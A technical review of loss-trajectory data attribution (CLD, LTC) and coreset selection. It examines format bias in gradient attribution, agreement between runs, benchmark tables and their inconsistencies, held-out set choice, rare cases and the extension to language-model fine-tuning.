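*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient alignment reflects what a question is about or how the answer is written. The researchers rewrote five question-answering benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, school science, arithmetic and code, in seven answer formats each, which produced 35 datasets. Each format was a two-way judgment such as true or false, a choice of four labelled options, or structured text. Any two datasets could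 share a benchmark, a format or neither.

For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that represent individual words, so that two answers would not look similar just for sharing letters. They then averaged the cosines between the gradients of every pair of examples from two datasets.

Gradients of individual examples are noisy, which pulls the average cosine between two datasets' gradients towards zero. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing this average by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if the gradients have an average cosine of 0.25 within one dataset, 0.16 within the other and 0.08 between the two, the corrected value is 0.08/√(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4.

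The corrected cosines were about 0.4 between datasets with the same class of format but different benchmarks, and about zero between datasets with the same questions but different classes of format. This held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from early in pretraining to the finished models.

They found the same preference in the fine-tuning data chosen by LESS, the gradient-based selection method. For the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. For the reasoning tasks in BBH, it selected answers with written-out reasoning at 2.4 times their share, and for TyDiQA it selected short answers at 1.9 times.

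Kim and colleagues do not claim that these selections are bad. Training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores, and retraining would then confirm the attribution. But this would not show that the selected examples taught the model the subject, and the benefit might disappear on a test of the same subject in a different format.

A loss-trajectory score would probably show a similar preference in language models. When a model learns to answer with a single letter, its loss should drop on all multiple-choice questions at about the same time, whatever the subject, and large early drops strongly affect a correlation. Logging losses on Kim and colleagues' rewritten questions during fine-tuning would test this. If losses moved together for unrelated questions in the same format, but not for the same question in two formats, the score would be measuring format.

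### Agreement between runs

Scores from one run are more useful if another run would rank the examples the same way. Nagaraj et al. and Lee et al. report opposite results on this, from very different experiments.

| | CLD on ImageNet | MAGIC on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Correlation with the held-out loss changes | Effect of removal on the held-out loss |
| What it scores | Photographs | Blocks of 512 tokens |
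| Training covered | 90 epochs | Short windows |
| Difference between runs | Random seed | Seed, batch size, optimiser or damping |
| Agreement | Average difference below 0.00001 | Rank correlation of −0.01 to +0.09 |

The CLD figure is far below the ordinary noise between runs, and the held-out images make it even harder to explain. The paper says that each seed in its experiments also gets its own held-out split. If the stability test followed this procedure, each run compared the training images with a different set of held-out images. Even if the average loss changes of two such sets had a correlation of 0.99, the scores would typically differ by around 0.01. A difference of 0.00001 would require a correlation of about 0.99999999.

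Nagaraj and colleagues trained ten models to compute CLD for their attribution tests, which is also odd. If every run gives practically the same scores, one model would have been enough, although scores for single queries may be noisier than those for class averages.

To settle this, one could first compare the final losses of the five networks to confirm that the seeds changed the training runs. One could then recompute the scores twice, once with a shared held-out set and once with separate ones, and publish the rank correlation within each class and the overlap between the top 10% of images. These two measures are more informative than an average difference because a coreset depends on the ranking.

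Lee and colleagues found low agreement because MAGIC estimates what a block did in one run, including effects that depend on when the block appeared and what the model had already learned. Their scores predicted the results of retraining well within that run but hardly at all in others. Patterns for whole formats did carry over between runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores.

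Both findings could be correct, because a score can be stable without measuring influence. For example, the number of green pixels in a photograph is the same in every run, but it doesn't measure the photograph's influence. If the influence rankings from two runs have a correlation of r, a score that never changes between runs can have a correlation of at most about √r with the influence in any one run. For r = 0.09, the top of Lee and colleagues' range, the limit is 0.3.

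The limit does not apply to influence averaged over many runs, which is what the CLD attribution tests measured. A stable loss-trajectory score might be a reasonable guide to which images usually matter, but it would be a poor way to explain why one particular network made an error.

### Comparisons that are missing

Nagaraj and colleagues compared the loss-trajectory score with TracIn, TRAK and Arnoldi, but not with the methods that have since predicted retraining best, such as MAGIC over short windows or AdamW-influence. A comparison with EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation that did well on CIFAR-10 in Kreer and colleagues' tests, would also help.

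It would be just as useful to compare CLD with simple baselines. One baseline would give a score of 1 to every training image of the query's class and 0 to all others. For a frog query, this should have a positive LDS, because random halves of CIFAR-10 contain varying numbers of frogs (2,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 34), and a model trained on more frogs will probably do better on the query. A score based only on how early the network learned each image might also have a positive LDS. If CLD did no better than these baselines, its loss curves would add little.

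The tests also leave out the images that score lowest for a query. To find out whether conflicting images do harm, one could remove these images, retrain, and see whether the loss on the query falls. As a control, one could remove images that the model learned equally late but that have higher scores.

The biggest gap is the lack of tests on language models. Neither the CLD paper nor the LTC paper by Nagaraj and colleagues tests a loss-trajectory score on text, and the three 2026 studies by Deng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues do not include one.

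Someone could fill this gap without any new retraining. Lee and colleagues released the checkpoints for their four main windows, the lists of blocks they removed and the results of all 48 retraining runs per window. Someone could repeat one window, measure the loss on its 25,600 blocks and eight held-out problems after each of the 100 steps, and compute the loss-trajectory scores. This would take about a third as much computing as the 48 retraining runs, and the LDS would be directly comparable with those of MAGIC and the gradient product.

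## How well the score chooses training subsets

Attribution estimates how each example affected a model trained on all the data, whereas a coreset is judged by how well a new model performs after training on the coreset alone. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a representative subset, and a subset can be unrepresentative even if every image in it is helpful.

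### Why the best images may not make the best subset

Suppose 80% of the frogs in a test set are green and 20% are spotted, and a classifier's error rate on each kind is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of training images of that kind. The first green image lowers the average error by 40 percentage points and the first spotted one by 10, so a score computed for each image separately ranks every green image above every spotted one. If the coreset consists of the four top-ranked images, all four are green and the average error is 36%. Replacing one of them with a spotted image lowers the average error to 30%.

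CLD has the same weakness because an image's score does not depend on which other images are already in the coreset. Taking equal numbers of images from each class guarantees variety between classes but not within them.

Which images are best also depends on the size of the coreset. In the CLD paper's experiments, DUAL, which favours images the network is uncertain about, did very badly with small coresets. A network trained on the 5% of ImageNet that DUAL chose reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for a random 5%. With 75% of ImageNet, DUAL had the highest accuracy of any method, 69.9% compared with 68.4% for random selection. Hard images are presumably useful once the network has learned the basics from easy ones. CLD, however, uses the same ranking at every coreset size.

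### The CLD experiments

Nagaraj and colleagues tested CLD on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, scoring the images with a ResNet-18 and training the same architecture on the coresets. They ran each experiment with five seeds and drew a new held-out set for each seed. Every coreset had the same number of images from each class, so a 10% coreset of CIFAR-100 had 45 images per class.

They compared CLD with random selection and 14 other methods. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for some of these methods. D²-Pruning links similar images in a graph to select a subset that is both difficult and varied. CCS takes images from across the whole range of a difficulty score, here area under the margin.

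| Dataset and coreset size | Random | Forgetting | CCS | D²-Pruning | DUAL | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 32.8 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 35.6 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 43.2 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| ImageNet, 5% | 39.8 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 16.2 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet, 10% | 51.2 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
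| ImageNet, 50% | 64.1 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet, 75% | 68.4 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

Training on all the available images gave 71.0% on CIFAR-100 and 69.9% on ImageNet.

CLD beat random selection at every subset size in the table. Random selection is hard to beat; on 10% of ImageNet, 12 of the 14 other methods did worse. In *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling*, Chang and Khanna (2025) also call plain stochastic gradient descent, which draws its examples at random, a surprisingly strong baseline.

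The advantage over random selection is still modest. Judging by the random results at 10% and 30%, a random sample of about 14% of ImageNet would match CLD's 10%. By the CLD paper's compute figures, scoring ImageNet and then training a ResNet-50 on a 10% coreset takes more compute than training a ResNet-50 on a random 30%. A ResNet-18 trained on a random 30% reached 60.9% accuracy, seven points higher than one trained on CLD's 10%. Someone who already has all the data and needs only one model would do better to train on more random images.

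### Is CLD always within 1% of the best method?

Nagaraj and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that CLD coresets "remain within 1% of more computationally expensive baselines even when not leading". This holds on ImageNet, where CLD has the best accuracy for most coreset sizes and is never more than 0.5 points behind.

The claim does not hold on CIFAR-100. In the tables of the August preprint, D²-Pruning leads CLD by 1.1 points at 5%, 2.1 at 20% and 2.8 at 50%. Five methods do better than CLD at 50%. The claim refers to "more computationally expensive" methods, but DUAL needs less computation than CLD and still leads it by at least 1.3 points at both 20% and 50%. The web page *CLD* states the claim more cautiously, as "usually within ~1%".

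Nagaraj and colleagues made a similar claim for LTC, but their own results also contradict it. On CIFAR-100, LTC was behind the best method by 2.2 points at a coreset size of 1%, 2.9 at 3% and 2.8 at 7%.

Three of the methods that beat CLD on CIFAR-100 at 20% and 50% spread their selection over different kinds of image. D²-Pruning and CCS do this directly, and DUAL adds random sampling that it adjusts to the coreset's size. This suggests that CLD's larger coresets lack variety. That explanation is incomplete, though, because EL2N also beat CLD at both sizes, and it only takes the images with the largest early errors.

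To add variety, Nagaraj and colleagues applied CCS's rule to CLD scores, so the coreset included images from every part of the CLD ranking. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell at every coreset size they tested. They conclude that CLD reduces bias by itself and needs no such addition. The result better supports a narrower conclusion, that taking images from the bottom of the CLD ranking is a poor way to add variety. There are other ways, such as avoiding near-copies among the high-scoring images. The classes are balanced because the selection rule fixes the number of images per class, which it would do with any score.

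### Oddities in the tables

Small differences between methods deserve caution, because several of the reported numbers are hard to explain.

The CLD paper probably reuses older CIFAR-100 results for random selection, forgetting and the other baselines it shares with the LTC paper. The baseline accuracies in the two papers agree to within 0.01 points, even though the LTC experiments drew coresets from all 50,000 training images and the CLD experiments from 45,000. New runs on the smaller dataset should have given visibly different numbers, since going from 4,500 random images to 5,000 raised accuracy by 0.6 points in the LTC results. If the CLD paper does reuse the older results, the comparison is slightly unfair to CLD, because those baselines had more images to train on and some also had access to the test set when choosing them.

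The standard deviations are odd too. The Cal baseline has the same standard deviations as random selection at all 14 coreset sizes up to 10%, which looks like a copying error. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviations for the eight baselines that are new in the CLD paper, including D²-Pruning and DUAL, fall steadily as the coreset grows from 5% to 75%. At each size, all eight are within 0.04 of one another. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so standard deviations from real runs should be much less regular. Publishing the individual runs would show where the figures come from. Until then, D²-Pruning's lead over CLD and CLD's lead over other methods are equally uncertain.

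On ImageNet, the accuracy of random selection falls from 68.8% to 68.4% to 68.1% as the coreset grows from 70% to 75% to 80% of the data. The reported standard deviations are at most 0.04, far too small to explain the drop, so differences of half a point between methods at these sizes mean little, regardless of their error bars. With a 10% coreset, CLD's 2.6-point lead over random selection is much more likely to be real than its 0.6-point lead over forgetting.

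### Choosing images for a different network

Nagaraj and colleagues also used the ResNet-18 scores to choose ImageNet coresets for four other networks, and compared them with coresets chosen from each network's own loss log. The table gives the accuracies with 10% coresets.

| Network trained on the coreset | ResNet-18 scores | Its own scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
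| DenseNet-121 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| VGG-19 | 53.2 | 54.1 |

Across all the coreset sizes and networks tested, using ResNet-18 scores instead of the larger network's own scores lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. That is small, but it is about a third of CLD's advantage over random selection at 10%. The experiment had no random coresets for the larger networks, so it shows that ResNet-18 scores work about as well as the larger network's own, but not how much either improves on random selection.

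All five networks are convolutional. Nagaraj and colleagues had earlier tested LTC on a transformer, Swin-T, where using ResNet-18 scores lowered performance by 2.8 points with a 10% subset and 2.3 points with a 30% subset. Both drops exceed the 2% limit stated in the LTC paper's abstract. The Swin-T result is more relevant because most large models are now transformers, but the CLD experiments did not repeat the test.

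Absolute accuracies differ more between the two papers than the choice of score can plausibly explain. On a 5% coreset selected with ResNet-18 scores, DenseNet-121 reached 55.9% in the LTC experiments and 45.2% in the CLD experiments, although both papers list the same training settings. ResNet-34 reached 46.2% with LTC and 46.9% with CLD. LTC's use of the test set cannot be the main reason for the difference, because it should have helped both networks.

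### Scoring from early checkpoints

On ImageNet, Nagaraj and colleagues computed CLD from only the first 30 or 45 epochs. The resulting coresets gave nearly the same accuracy as those computed from all 90 epochs. Using every second epoch made no difference, and using every third reduced accuracy slightly.

The first learning-rate cut comes at epoch 30, so a log of the first 30 epochs contains none of the sudden drops in loss that follow the cuts. CLD can evidently choose a good coreset without these drops, even though they can dominate a correlation over the full run. One could therefore stop the scoring run at epoch 30, and because the learning rate is constant until then, stopping early would not change the earlier epochs.

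It is less clear what information the losses from the early epochs provide. If they mainly indicate which images the network learns early, a simpler measure, such as each image's average loss over the first 30 epochs, might choose equally good coresets. Comparing this average with the score at several coreset sizes would require no new scoring runs.

The coresets could have contained different images and still trained equally accurate models. Scores from a short log could therefore be good enough for choosing a coreset but wrong for many individual images. Before relying on early scores for attribution, one would need to know how closely their ranking of the images matches the ranking from the full log.

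### Changing the held-out set

A different held-out set can produce a different coreset. Nagaraj and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-100's training images into 25,000 for training and a pool of 25,000. From the pool they made five held-out sets of 5,000 images each, using Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores:

- a random sample;
- the images with the lowest memorisation scores, which are mostly typical of their class;
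- those with the highest scores, which are mostly atypical or mislabelled;
- equal numbers from each range of scores;
- a sample with the same mix of scores as the pool.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on the 25,000 training images, computed CLD against each held-out set, and trained new networks on the resulting coresets.

The set with the highest memorisation scores gave worse coresets at every size. The set of typical images generally gave good ones, but the sample that matched the pool was the most reliable overall. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that a held-out set should contain some atypical images, because the test data probably do too. On the web page *CLD*, the first author therefore advises keeping the held-out set representative of each class.

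The experiment does not separate atypical images from mislabelled ones, because it used the labels without cleaning them. Wrong labels in the held-out set would harm the selection for almost any purpose, but correctly labelled, unusual images would harm it only if the test data contained fewer of them. Repeating the experiment without the mislabelled images would show how much each contributes.

### Conflicting with what?

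If changing the held-out set changes which images score well, an image is "conflicting" only relative to that set. For example, the loss on the rare frog that the network learned late changed by (−0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4). Suppose the losses on common held-out frogs change by (−0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0) and those on rare ones by (−0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5). The rare frog's CLD score then depends on how many of the held-out frogs are rare.

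| Share of rare frogs in the held-out set | CLD score of the rare training frog |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.99 |
| 50% | −0.32 |
| 60% | +0.51 |
| 90% | +0.93 |

The image, its label and the training run are the same in every row, so anyone who reports that an image is conflicting should say which held-out data it conflicts with. A wildlife survey that needs to recognise rare frogs and a company that sorts ordinary holiday photographs would reach opposite conclusions about this image.

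Small held-out sets make this problem worse for rare kinds of images because they may contain no examples of them. If a kind of frog makes up 2% of its class, there is a 77% chance that it is missing from ImageNet's held-out set, which has about 13 images per class. With CIFAR-100's 50 per class, the chance is 36%.

### Does discarding low-scoring images remove rare cases?

The large ImageNet coresets come closest to testing whether conflicting images do harm. A 90% coreset leaves out the lowest-scoring tenth of each class, which contains the most strongly conflicting images. The network trained on it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for all the data and 69.1% for a random 90%. An 80% coreset gave 69.9%. On average, then, removing the lowest-scoring tenth or fifth of the images did not reduce accuracy, but improved it very little, if at all.

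Even this result is not specific to CLD. At 90%, CCS, D²-Pruning, GraphCut, Dyn-Unc and DUAL all have exactly the same accuracy of 70.12%. Six different ways of choosing subsets are unlikely to give identical accuracies, which is another reason to want the individual runs.

Training only on the lowest-scoring tenth is a different test and would not settle the question. A network trained almost entirely on odd photographs will do badly on typical ones, but the same photographs might still help a network that also trains on typical images.

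Average accuracy can also hide a large loss on rare kinds of images. If these make up 2% of the test set and a coreset halves the network's accuracy on them, from 50% to 25%, this lowers overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. Nagaraj and colleagues treat a coreset as matching the full dataset if its accuracy is within 0.5 points, and CLD meets this standard with 75% of ImageNet. They do not report accuracy on rare kinds of images separately.

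We have good reason to expect some loss, because the highly memorised images that Feldman and Zhang found especially valuable are often learned late. Their pairs of strongly linked training and test images allow a direct check without training. If CLD discards the training images in these pairs more often than random selection would, it is removing images that particular test cases depend on.

Rare cases can matter most. *Data Selection through Scenario-Balanced Coresets for Trajectory Prediction*, on predicting the movements of nearby vehicles, notes that easy and medium driving scenes dominate the data while dense traffic is under-represented, so it balances the coreset by scene type. An average over all held-out driving scenes would mostly reflect the easy ones, so dense-traffic scenes could score low just because they are rare. CLD could score each type of scene separately, as it already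 does for each class, if the scene types are labelled.

When the rare kinds are unknown, one still needs to tell a rare image from a mislabelled one. Tong, Liu and colleagues, in *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning* (continual learning trains a model on a series of tasks, keeping a few old examples so that it doesn't forget earlier ones), point out that models learn ambiguous and noisy examples poorly even when trained on the full dataset. A high final loss is therefore a sign of noise, while an example whose loss falls late may be a rare case worth keeping. A large image classifier that memorises its training labels will reach a low loss even on mislabelled images, so one would have to measure the final loss with a network that had not trained on the image. If that network can predict the image's label from similar images elsewhere in the data, the label is probably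 right.

### Fine-tuning language models

The published coreset results for LTC and CLD appear to come entirely from the Purdue University group that proposed them, and they cover only image classification. An independent replication on CIFAR-100 would take little compute and could resolve most of the oddities in the tables.

Text usually comes without class labels, which raises a further problem. On images, CLD's selection rule ensures that the coreset contains every class. Without a substitute for this rule, the top-ranked fine-tuning examples could come mostly from one task or share one answer format. Jain and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments by choosing half of each subset at random.

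Of the methods designed for fine-tuning language models, S2L (Yang and colleagues) is the most similar to CLD. It samples from groups of examples with similar loss trajectories, so the subset still includes examples that the model learned late. But S2L uses no held-out data, so it cannot identify which groups are relevant to a particular target.

The two approaches could be combined by forming groups as S2L does, then using the loss-trajectory score to choose examples within each group. Comparing this with random choices from the same groups, at the same subset size, would show whether selecting for agreement with the held-out losses helps when the subset is already varied. The test should include a target made up of rare cases, where the two ways of choosing are most likely to differ.
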